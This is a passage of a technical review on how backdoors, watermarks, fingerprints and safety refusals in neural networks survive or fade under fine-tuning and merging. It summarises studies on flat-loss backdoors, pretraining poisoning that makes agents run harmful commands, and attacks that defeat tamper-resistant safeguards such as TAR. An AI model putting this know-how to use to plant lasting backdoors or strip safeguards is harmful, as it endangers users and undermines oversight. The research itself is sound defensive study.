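If sharp directions make refusal fragile, a backdoor with a flat loss should last longer. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to keep the backdoor's loss low throughout the region around their weights, then fine-tuned them on clean images. They then mixed each backdoored model's weights with those of its fine-tuned copy. As the fine-tuned share increased, the loss on triggered images rose steadily and the attack success rate fell almost to zero for an ordinary backdoor, while both stayed nearly constant for the flat one.

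However, the gradients during clean fine-tuning also remained small in these models, so training pushed the weights less. The plots therefore cannot show how much of the survival came from flatness and how much from the weights moving a shorter distance.

*Neurotoxin* (2022) directly measured curvature for backdoors in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model. It computed the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian of the backdoor's own loss, using poisoned data. Both were lower for the paper's new backdoor than for an ordinary one, and the new backdoor lasted longer.

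Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, derive a bound that combines curvature with the alignment of gradients. They studied models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. In the notation used here, one step of clean fine-tuning changes the backdoor's loss by at most

−η(gₚ · g_new) + ½κη²‖g_new‖²

where κ is an upper limit on the curvature along the step. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, the backdoor cannot weaken as long as η is at most 0.4/κ. Lowering κ from 100 to 1 raises that limit from 0.004 to 0.4.

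If the cosine is exactly zero, the bound does not guarantee that any step size is harmless to the backdoor. The paper's alignment theorem shows only that the cosine is not negative, but its claim that a small enough step does no harm requires it to be positive. The bound also covers only a single step within a small region around the released weights, while ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps and may leave that region.

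The backdoor's attack success rate was between 96.3% and 99.99% after each of four fine-tuning defences. One of those defences had reduced the success rate of an earlier version of the attack to 1.6%. The new version changed the trigger, the choice of poisoned examples and the training losses, so these rates do not isolate the effect of curvature.

Flatness is also hard to separate from how thoroughly a model has learned the backdoor. Liang and colleagues prove that, near their solution, the largest curvature of one of their training losses is at most a constant times the loss. For example, if the model gives a single target token probability p, the loss is −ln p and its curvature with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p). Raising p from 99% to 99.99% cuts both about a hundredfold. This may partly explain why more strongly trained backdoors survived better in coding agents.

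### Smoothing a backdoor away

Work on removing backdoors appears to point the other way. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, found that backdoored image classifiers sat in unusually sharp minima and that fine-tuning which reached a smoother minimum removed the backdoor. These are their results for one common attack:

| Fine-tuning on clean images | Largest eigenvalue | ASR | Accuracy on clean images |
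|---|---|---|---|
| None | 574 | 100% | 93% |
| Whole network | 4.4 | 4.9% | 86% |
| Last layer, ordinary gradient descent | 556 | 98% | 90% |
| Last layer, using the Fisher matrix | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88% |

The eigenvalues describe the loss on clean images, whereas *Neurotoxin* measured the loss on poisoned data. The findings are compatible because a model can have a sharp loss on clean images and a flat loss on triggered ones. Karim and colleagues suggest that the clean loss becomes sharp because the model has to fit two different kinds of data at once. Sharpness and the backdoor disappeared together, but fine-tuning also changed other things about the models, so the smoothing may not have caused the removal.

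*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) supports the link between backdoors and high curvature with a theorem. It proves that the upper bound on curvature is higher for backdoored models than for clean ones, though this does not show that the curvature itself is higher.

A model can also contain a backdoor when its loss on clean data is smooth, so developers cannot use a smooth loss to rule one out. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared backdoors written directly into the weights with backdoors learned from poisoned data. The handcrafted ones had Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller, according to *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), although for some models the two kinds were similar. The 2025 paper also examined a simple classifier of handwritten digits, in which poisoning barely raised the largest curvature with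 respect to the weights but greatly raised the curvature with respect to the input image.

### Watermarks: flatness without a measurement

The evidence for watermarks comes from image models. In *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained image generators to hide a 100-bit message in every picture and to keep it readable when random noise shifted the weights. After about 5,000 steps of fine-tuning a face generator, a decoder still read more than 80% of the bits in its pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Two earlier watermarks disappeared within about 100 steps.

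The quadratic approximation shows what training with noise achieves. If the noise in each weight is uniform between −b and b, it raises the average watermark loss by about

(b²/6) Tr(H)

Training against noise therefore lowers the sum of the curvatures, but a single sharp direction may contribute little to that sum. If a million directions each have a curvature of 0.01 and one more has a curvature of 200, that one accounts for only 2% of the total. Fine-tuning that happened to move the weights in that direction could still erase the watermark.

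Two other studies of image classifiers plotted the loss. *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2023) plotted the watermark's loss along the line between a watermarked model and its fine-tuned copy, and found that it could stay lower when training had flattened the loss. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) drew the path of fine-tuning on a contour map of the loss on trigger images. Such plots show the loss in only one or two directions out of millions, so they can't replace eigenvalues. There seem to be no measurements of curvature for text watermarks.

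Even a flat loss might not protect a text watermark, because a very small rise can erase it. Suppose that a watermarked model chooses green tokens 35% of the time and an ordinary model 25% of the time. The KL divergence between these two choices is

0.35 ln(0.35/0.25) + 0.65 ln(0.65/0.75) ≈ 0.025

so the property loss may have to rise by only 0.025 per token for the watermark to vanish. The loss of a backdoor has to rise by about 0.69 for its target output to fall from near certainty to 50%. With equal curvature, the weights could move about five times as far before the backdoor lost half its probability as before the watermark was gone. Comparing the curvature of two properties is therefore not enough to say which will last longer.

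### Whose loss is flat and whose is sharp?

A property lasts longer when its own loss is flat, because a given change to the weights then does less damage to it. An attacker's progress depends on the curvature of a different loss, the one the attacker trains on. That curvature affects which changes training makes to the weights and how fast it makes them, and the attacker progresses more slowly when the loss is sharp.

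Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the training loss. Suppose an attacker's loss has a curvature of 1 in the direction that removes refusals. If no other direction had a higher curvature, a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum in one step. If another direction has a curvature of 10,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002, and covering half the distance takes about 3,500 steps. Some proposed safeguards try to create such high curvature, though a different optimiser can reduce its effect.

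A watermark can also benefit from a sharp loss on the model's ordinary task. In *WaterMAS*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024) stored a small image in the values of secretly chosen weights in vision models. They then trained the other weights to make the task loss sharp around the chosen ones. The mark remained readable after 25 epochs of fine-tuning on the same task.

Someone who knows which weights carry the watermark can still overwrite them, but doing so makes the model less accurate. With 3,072 marked weights, erasing the watermark raised the error rate by 37 percentage points in one model, 10 in another and only 1.4 in a third. The protection also works only if the person changing the weights wants to keep the model useful.

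*Antibody* (2026) protects refusal by making the loss on harmful answers flat, which seems to break the rule about attackers. That loss is high while refusals are intact, and the method searches for weights from which small movements hardly lower it. Harmful examples then produce only weak gradients and have less influence on training. "Flat" here means that the slope is small, whereas a sharp loss slows an attacker by limiting the size of the steps. Because a model that resists learning harmful answers mostly keeps its refusals, the method also makes refusal insensitive to small changes. An attacker who trains for longer may still reach the edge of the flat region, and the curvature at the released weights does not show how far away that edge is.

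## How much training put the property there, and what remains after it seems gone

Pretraining uses far more text than any later stage of training, so a developer who adds a watermark or refusals afterwards makes a comparatively small change to the model. We might therefore expect a property to last longer if the developer embeds it with more data or at an earlier stage. Experiments give some evidence that using more data helps, and less evidence that starting earlier does.

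### Watermarks with 225 times as much training

Gloaguen and colleagues trained three watermarked versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The first learned the KGW watermark in the usual way, after ordinary pretraining, from about 40 million tokens. The second also learned it after pretraining, but from about 9 billion tokens. The third started from random weights and learned language and the watermark together, also from about 9 billion tokens. The team then fine-tuned each model and measured the true positive rate of watermark detection on news-style text at a false positive rate of 1%.

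| Fine-tuning | 40 million tokens, added later | 9 billion tokens, added later | 9 billion tokens, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics, 500 steps | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

More watermark training helped in every row, but much less against web text than against mathematics. Assuming that detection scores have a standard deviation of 1, which roughly fits the results at both 1% and 5% FPR, the average score after 2,500 steps on web text was about 2.3 for the usual watermark and between 2.5 and 2.7 for the other two. After mathematics, it was about 2.2 for the usual watermark and 3.1 and 3.5 for the others. Because almost every text was detectable before fine-tuning, the TPRs cannot show whether the extra data made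 the watermark stronger at release or slower to fade.

Teaching the watermark early in training helped it survive fine-tuning on mathematics but made it slightly less likely to survive fine-tuning on web text. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on watermarked predictions learns to associate the missing watermark with mathematics, and so keeps the watermark elsewhere. This would not protect the watermark from fine-tuning on web text, which resembles the news-style text used in the test. However, the comparison uses only one small model of each kind, and the model that learned the watermark later also had more training in total. The researchers think the gains are too small for a watermark to survive long fine-tuning, and that the method is expensive for large models.

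### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a general reason why the amount of data should matter. They treat a language model as a text compressor. Storing a token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. A dataset's compression rate is its compressed length divided by its original length. Lowering the training loss is equivalent to lowering this rate.

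Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (alignment, such as examples of safe answers) and a still smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the compression rates on D₁ and D₂, normalized to make them comparable. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. Then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, fine-tuning worsens compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. (The printed normalization subtracts the rate from a constant, which would make a rise an improvement, but the paper treats a rise as damage.)

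Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and compare it to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one. In this comparison, the size of a dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to how far the spring stretches.

The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, which is an important weakness. Under this assumption, the model's prediction at each point in a text is an average of the datasets, weighted by size. Suppose 1% of a million pretraining examples of some request contain refusals, as do all of a thousand alignment examples. The average is 1.1%, but a real model fine-tuned on the thousand examples would refuse far more often, because it was trained on them last. The theorem has no term for order, so it cannot show that early training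 outlasts late training. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

To test what they call resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. For each pair of copies, they then trained each one on the other's answers. Training the later copy on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. For Llama 2 7B on safety data, the loss was 0.2845 when the last copy was trained on the first copy's answers, and 0.2883 when the first was trained on the last copy's answers.

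These results are consistent with a pull towards pretraining but do not establish one. Each later copy had already passed through the earlier state, so the earlier answers should be easy for it to predict whatever happened in pretraining. The two directions also used different answers as targets, and some answers are easier to predict than others.

The second experiment tested rebound, a quick return to earlier behaviour after alignment. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models given more safe or positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more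 pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

A model that starts with a higher score has further to fall, which could explain part of the faster decline but not the lower end point. The reversing data also directly opposed the first training, so the experiment does not separate ordinary learning of the new answers from any pull back toward pretrained behavior.

### Later tests of elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate these two effects in theory. Let S be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. In the simplest version of their result, which looks only at the first word of a reply and lets training adjust each word's score separately, one step of supervised fine-tuning changes S by about

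ηS(1 − S)[(a − b) · p − S‖a‖² + (1 − S)‖b‖²]

Here a is the set of probabilities for the opening words when the model refuses, b is the set when it complies, and p is the set in the training data. This assumes that refusals and harmful answers open with different words. The term with p is the driving force of the new data, and the other two terms are the rebound.

The sum of squares ‖a‖² is 1 if every refusal opens with the same word and 0.2 if five words are equally common. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, opens harmful answers with five equally common words, and is trained on data that favour neither kind of opening. The bracket is −0.88 if its refusals always open with the same word and −0.16 if they open with five equally common words. Refusals that always open with the same word therefore start to fade more than five times as fast as refusals with five openings.

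Experiments support the direction of this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single repeated sentence to answers in ten writing styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster in later training, even when the later data were the harmless Alpaca instructions. A developer who wants refusals to last may therefore gain more from varied examples than from repetition.

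The same team found that models returned quickly to their original level of safety whether the first stage of training had been short or long. Models trained on harmful advice also stopped giving it within a few steps of training on good advice. Fine-tuned behaviour was easy to reverse in both directions, so the results are not evidence of a special resistance to alignment.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked more directly for movement back towards the pretrained model. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen at random or by the size of their gradients. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 3.2%.

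| Model | Examples | Compliance with harmful requests | KL from pretrained model | KL from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen | Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama | Large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama | Medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

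Examples with large gradients did the most damage and left both models closer to their pretrained versions than other examples did. But Llama stayed much closer to the aligned model than to the pretrained one, even though its compliance rose almost fivefold. A model can evidently lose many of its refusals without moving most of the way back to its pretrained version.

The direction of the gradients gives weaker support. Bach and colleagues compared it with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained weights, using only the weights that alignment had changed most. In parts of the last layer, the cosine between the two directions was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones in Qwen, and 0.104 and 0.102 in Llama. The middle layers showed no difference.

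### Backdoors from pretraining

Backdoors provide another test, because an attacker who posts text on the web may get it into a model's pretraining data long before safety training begins. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studied three such backdoors in models of up to 7 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. One of the backdoors made the model evade its safety training.

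Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% carried the backdoor. All later training used clean data. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a triggered request produced the command.

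In the largest model, a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. For a trigger made of a rare string of characters, the rates at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. These rates count a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so they are not comparable with an ASR from single attempts. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts implies only that the average attempt succeeded at least 8% of the time.

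The ASR was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. The model learned the format during clean SFT, and the backdoor appeared. A developer who knew the trigger and tested the base model in that format could have wrongly concluded that pretraining had not implanted the backdoor.

After all the training, the attack success rate for the ordinary trigger was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. The larger models may also have learned the backdoor better in the first place, and the low scores after pretraining don't rule this out.

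Both the amount and the form of the poisoned text affected the final ASR. In single runs with the rare trigger, it was 20.0% when 0.1% of the data carried the backdoor, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (about 2,500 documents). The team attributes the small rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise. With the ordinary trigger, the same quantity of poisoned text in a different design left an ASR of 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

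Planting a backdoor during pretraining doesn't protect it from later training aimed at its behaviour. Poisoned pretraining data had taught Souly and colleagues' 6.9-billion-weight model to switch to German. They fine-tuned it on examples that simulated alignment against this behaviour, and after 250 steps the ASR was close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 or more such examples brought the ASR below 30%. The clean data that Hu and colleagues used wasn't aimed at the backdoor's behaviour in this way, which may explain much of the difference in results.

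### Safety in the pretraining data

Developers can also use pretraining to make models safer by leaving out dangerous material or adding examples of safe behavior. The strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

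O'Brien and colleagues considered resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning modest in absolute terms even before later work found that rescaling the weights can cancel the measured benefit. They reasoned that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run more, and they expected good training data on genuinely dangerous subjects to be harder to get than computing power.

Filtering affects what a model remembers, but the filtered models still answered questions about the missing subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such passages. Training on deliberately false biology gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

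Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, whose pretraining data had been filtered for harmful text in general, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because these come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to comply with harmful requests needs no precise facts and can arise from many kinds of text.

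Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added example refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. They added this material from the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%, using only safe text until then. They pretrained another model only on safe text. All the models then went through the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems.

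Immediately after pretraining, the models that started receiving safety material 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest under ordinary sampling. Including safety material from the beginning of pretraining was best only with a generation method that discards continuations the model itself is likely to label as harmful.

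The models that started later were also trained on less safety material, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from amount. Still, starting at 20% could give better results than starting immediately, even with less of the material, so neither starting earlier nor using more material is reliably better. Training on safe text alone gave poor results, which fits the distinction between retention and exclusion, because a model never trained on text about harmful requests has had little chance to learn how to respond to them.

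### Suppression and erasure

Suppression means that a model no longer shows a property but would regain it faster than a model that never had it. Erasure means that the earlier training gives no such head start. The difference can be measured as

saving = 1 − T_return / T_first

where T_return is the number of steps the model needs to regain the property and T_first is the number that a comparable model needs to learn it for the first time. If these are 50 and 500, the saving is 90%. Erasure corresponds to a saving of zero. An ASR, a TPR or a refusal rate cannot reveal the saving, because each measures only current behaviour.

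Huang and colleagues tested for suppression in three stages. They trained models to give safe answers, then trained them on unsafe answers until safety was back near its original level, and then trained them on the safe answers again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster safety returned in the third. The pattern also held for harmful advice and for positive and negative film reviews.

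The weights kept a measurable trace of the first training after it was reversed. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.376 in the base model. After reversal, it was −1.152 in a model first trained for 128 steps and −1.041 in one first trained for 1,024. On average, these models gave each token a probability about 25% and 40% higher, respectively, than the base model did, even though their safety scores had returned to the base model's level.

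Some of this trace may have little to do with safety. The safe answers came from another model, Qwen3-8B, so Gemma may have retained their style. The base model also had not gone through the reversal stage, which used the same requests. But neither point readily explains why longer training made safety itself return faster.

The formula for the change in S suggests how a trace can speed up recovery. Suppose two models both refuse 10% of harmful requests, so a test of the refusal rate alone can't distinguish them. The first has never had safety training and opens its refusals with five different words equally often. The second has lost its safety training but opens all of its refusals with "Sorry". Both open harmful answers with five other words equally often. If we train both on refusals that open with "Sorry", the bracket is 0.36 for the first model and 1.08 for the second, so the second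 at first regains refusal three times as fast as the first learns it.

However, a remaining trace does not necessarily speed up relearning. *Removing Information Content* includes a toy model with a single weight, trained on one harmful example and then on many safe ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred safe steps reduce the weight to about 0.000003. Its sign still reveals the harmful example's label exactly, but relearning the behaviour takes practically as long as starting from zero, so by the measure above the behaviour is almost erased.

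*Removing Information Content* also placed the same block of training at different points in the training of a language model with 160 million weights. Recovery was generally faster when the block came later, contrary to the idea that what a model learns first is always the hardest to remove.

### How quickly lost properties return

A model can regain supposedly unlearned knowledge without further training on it, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned circuit-broken models on Wikipedia text. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work in which small amounts of loosely related, harmless text restored what a model had apparently unlearned. They suggest that unlearning often makes answers containing the knowledge less likely but leaves their form intact, so related text can make them likely again. O'Brien and colleagues quote an older description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around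 abilities that remain underneath.

Retraining can also restore harmful behavior. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models that had learned to give harmful advice and then returned to normal needed only a few steps of the original training to give it again. Models that had lost their refusals regained them faster if their earlier safety training had been longer, but the team reports curves, with no single figure for the reduction in training to compare with the results for unlearned knowledge.

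Measurements of this kind seem to be missing for backdoors. The nearest evidence is indirect: some old triggers still worked after a second backdoor had replaced their original action, and clean SFT brought out a backdoor that had barely shown after pretraining. A direct test would be to remove a backdoor, retrain the model on a few triggered examples, and compare the number of steps it needs to relearn the backdoor with the number a clean model needs to learn it. The same test would work for a text watermark, with a small amount of watermarked text for retraining.

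### What persists when refusal does not

Fine-tuning can remove refusals quickly partly because the harmful answers often draw on knowledge the model already has. A hundred harmless examples can make a chat model comply with most harmful requests, but they cannot teach it the chemistry or biology that some of those answers need. The model learned that in pretraining, and safety training did not remove it.

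The same reasoning applies to a watermark that a developer adds after pretraining. The model first learned ordinary word frequencies, from far more text, and fine-tuning on ordinary text restores them. A backdoor from pretraining is the opposite case, because the model learned it before safety training.

This account applies better to knowledge than to willingness to help. Models learn that willingness largely from instruction data, which usually comes after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Alpaca can therefore strengthen a fairly recently learned tendency to answer at once, without returning the model to its pretrained state. That would be consistent with the Llama model that stopped refusing while staying close to its aligned version.

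## Training a property to survive simulated changes

Instead of just embedding a property earlier or with more data, some developers simulate later changes to the weights during training. They make a temporary copy of the model, change the copy as a user or an attacker might, measure how well the property survives, and adjust the original to improve that result. Researchers have tried this method on watermarks, fingerprints, backdoors and safeguards, and it has worked much better against merging than against attackers who fine-tune the model.

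### The shared objective

Training of this kind searches for weights θ that minimise

E[Lₚ(M(θ))] + λL_use(θ)

where M is a modification drawn at random, E is the average over such draws, Lₚ is the property loss, L_use is a loss that rises as the model gets worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much usefulness counts. The second term is necessary because a model overwritten with noise would resist tampering very well and be good for nothing.

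If M leaves the weights unchanged, the first term is the ordinary loss for embedding a property. If M adds random noise, minimizing that term is the training that flattened the watermark loss in image generators. Merging and fine-tuning are more realistic choices of M but harder to simulate.

The objective controls only the average property loss over the simulated changes. If the loss is 0.1 after 99 of 100 changes and 5 after the other one, the average is about 0.15. That may be acceptable when users change a model for their own purposes, but it does not protect against someone who searches for the change that produces the high loss.

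### A watermark trained to survive merging

Merging with an unwatermarked model dilutes a distilled watermark, so Scharff and colleagues built such a merge into the distillation itself. Their method, merge-adversarial training, starts with two copies of the unwatermarked model. One copy stays frozen, with weights θ_b, while the other, θ, learns the watermark. Each training step has four parts:

1. The frozen copy predicts the next token throughout a sample text. Adding the green bonus to these predictions produces the watermarked teacher.
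2. The program draws the base's share t at random between 0 and 0.9 and forms the merged model M(θ) = (1 − t)θ + tθ_b.
3. It measures the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and those of the merged model.
4. It changes θ to reduce that divergence, then discards the merged model.

Since the merge is a weighted sum, the gradient with respect to θ simply equals 1 − t times the gradient at the merged weights. The objective needs no separate term for usefulness, because the teacher is the original model with a small bonus added, and a model that matches it stays useful. The main drawback is that training takes about three times as many GPU-hours as ordinary distillation.

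On Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate of 1% by up to 51 percentage points under spherical merging (SLERP), and by 25 points on average. The table shows one realistic case, in which a user fine-tunes one copy of the watermarked model on mathematics and another on German, then merges the two equally.

| Test text | Ordinary watermark, the two parents | Ordinary watermark, merged | Merge-trained watermark, the two parents | Merge-trained watermark, merged |
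|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35%, 35% | 35% | 36%, 34% | 47% |
| German | 41%, 14% | 22% | 40%, 17% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 21%, 25% | 8% | 24%, 29% | 53% |

The two methods give similar results in the parent models, so training against merging gave little protection against fine-tuning. Merging the parents equally halves the change made by each round of fine-tuning, which could in principle partly restore any watermark. Here only the merge-trained watermark recovered, so the two methods differ greatly after merging.

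Scharff and colleagues trained only against straight-line averages with the unwatermarked model. The gains carried over to SLERP, which is not very surprising because the two methods nearly coincide for such similar models. TIES is a better test because it does not simply average the weights. In a TIES merge of the same two parents, the merge-trained watermark had a TPR of 49% on English text and 78% on German, compared with 30% and 54% for the ordinary watermark.

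Merge training also worked for AAR and KTH, the two other distilled watermarks that an equal merge with the unwatermarked model had nearly erased. Their TPRs after that merge rose to 88% and 87%. On a smaller Qwen model, with the Llama settings unchanged, the TPR after the same kind of merge rose less, from 27% to 45%.

### Is the watermark just stronger?

A watermark could survive dilution simply because it was stronger at the start. Suppose that the bias towards green tokens shrinks in proportion to the watermarked model's share of the merge, s = 1 − t. Training that minimised the average squared gap between the merged model's bias and the teacher's bias δ would then give the released model a bias of

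δ E[s] / E[s²]

For s spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, this is about 1.5δ. An equal merge would then keep 0.74δ instead of 0.5δ, but the watermark in the released model would be exaggerated.

Scharff and colleagues reject this explanation because the two methods had almost the same TPR before merging, 98.0% and 98.7% on English text, but both rates are too close to 100% to reveal a difference in strength. Text quality is better evidence. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to another model, was slightly higher than for the ordinary watermark in English but lower in German and French, so it does not consistently indicate a cruder watermark.

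An experiment on a model with a billion weights also counts against the proportional account. When the team fixed s at 0.3 instead of sampling it, perplexity rose from 6.3 to 9.4, as expected from a bias of 3.3δ. But the TPR after an equal merge fell from 60% to 40%, although such a strong bias should have raised it. Fixing the share gave worse results than sampling it even at a share of 0.3. Sampling evidently teaches the model something more than a stronger signal, though the experiments do not show what.

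Even with merge training, a watermark can survive only so much dilution. In the same small model, a merge weighted 90% toward the unwatermarked model left a TPR of 13%, even with sampling.

### Fingerprints and backdoors

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues had already used this design for fingerprints in *MergePrint* (2024). They simulated merging a model with its base, with the model making up only a tenth of the merge, and trained it so that the merged model would still answer a secret query with a chosen word. In a real merge of three models, two of them with fingerprints, each fingerprint appeared in at least 93% of replies to its query, even when its model contributed only 10%. Two earlier kinds of fingerprint nearly disappeared once the fingerprinted model's share fell to half.

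Yamabe and colleagues kept the simulated share fixed for their fingerprint, although a fixed share worked badly for the watermark. It probably suits a fingerprint better because a fingerprint only has to make one word the most likely reply to one query, and a larger share of the owner's model makes that word even more likely. A watermark has to bias almost every token by a suitable amount at every share.

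Backdoor researchers have used the same idea. Pham and colleagues trained "flat" backdoors into image classifiers by simulating small shifts in the weights. These backdoors also survived fine-tuning on clean images almost intact, so protection against one kind of change carried over to another, at least in small image models.

### TAR and the simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known safety method of this type, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The method is mainly meant to keep a model from regaining hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, so it is a case of exclusion rather than retention.

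TAR begins with a fragile safeguard that pushes the model's internal signals towards random values when it processes hazardous text. It then trains the model in two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps. The outer loop measures the property loss at several points along the attack, adds a penalty for losing ordinary skills, and updates the original weights. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this process 750 times.

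The team first used a property loss that rewarded the model for making the attacker's own loss as high as possible. The model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. The team then switched to rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

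The gradient is a greater difficulty than it was for merging. For an attack of one step, M(θ) = θ − η∇L_att(θ), and the gradient of the property loss with respect to the released weights is

(I − ηH_att) ∇Lₚ(M(θ))

where I is the identity matrix and H_att is the Hessian of the attacker's loss L_att. An attack of 64 steps adds 64 such factors, which are too expensive to compute for a large model. TAR leaves them out and treats the attack's total movement as fixed.

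The approximation leaves out how a change in the released weights would alter the attack's path, which is what the developer is trying to control. This omission can be large. In a direction where η times the curvature is 0.05, each step multiplies the influence of the starting point by 0.95. After 64 steps only about 4% of that influence remains, but the approximation counts it in full.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning after tests with 28 attacks, but the revised version reports 26 attacks and claims resistance to hundreds of steps. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% without a safeguard. After the attacks, it averaged 35.2% with TAR and scored between 61% and 66% with four other safeguards. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.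 A version of TAR for refusal was much less effective, with jailbreaks succeeding 64% of the time after tampering, compared with 73% for the ordinary chat model.

### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of TAR's test attacks with the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, but relying on a single run had made the safeguard look far stronger than it was.

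Tamirisa and colleagues later found an error that helps explain the gap. Their software had overridden the seeds they chose, so every ordering of examples in the tests had also occurred in TAR's training. After they fixed the error, the safeguard held for 500 steps in all five repeats of one attack, but by 1,000 steps the results varied widely.

Qi and colleagues also examined why the safeguard held. In attacks that tended to fail, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply, which probably damaged the model beyond recovery. Fine-tuning that avoided this early instability consistently regained most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their property loss partly to avoid an effect confined to the first steps, but some of TAR's protection apparently still came from such an effect. In most cases where the safeguard held, the attacked model had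 reportedly lost its general abilities too, which fits the same explanation.

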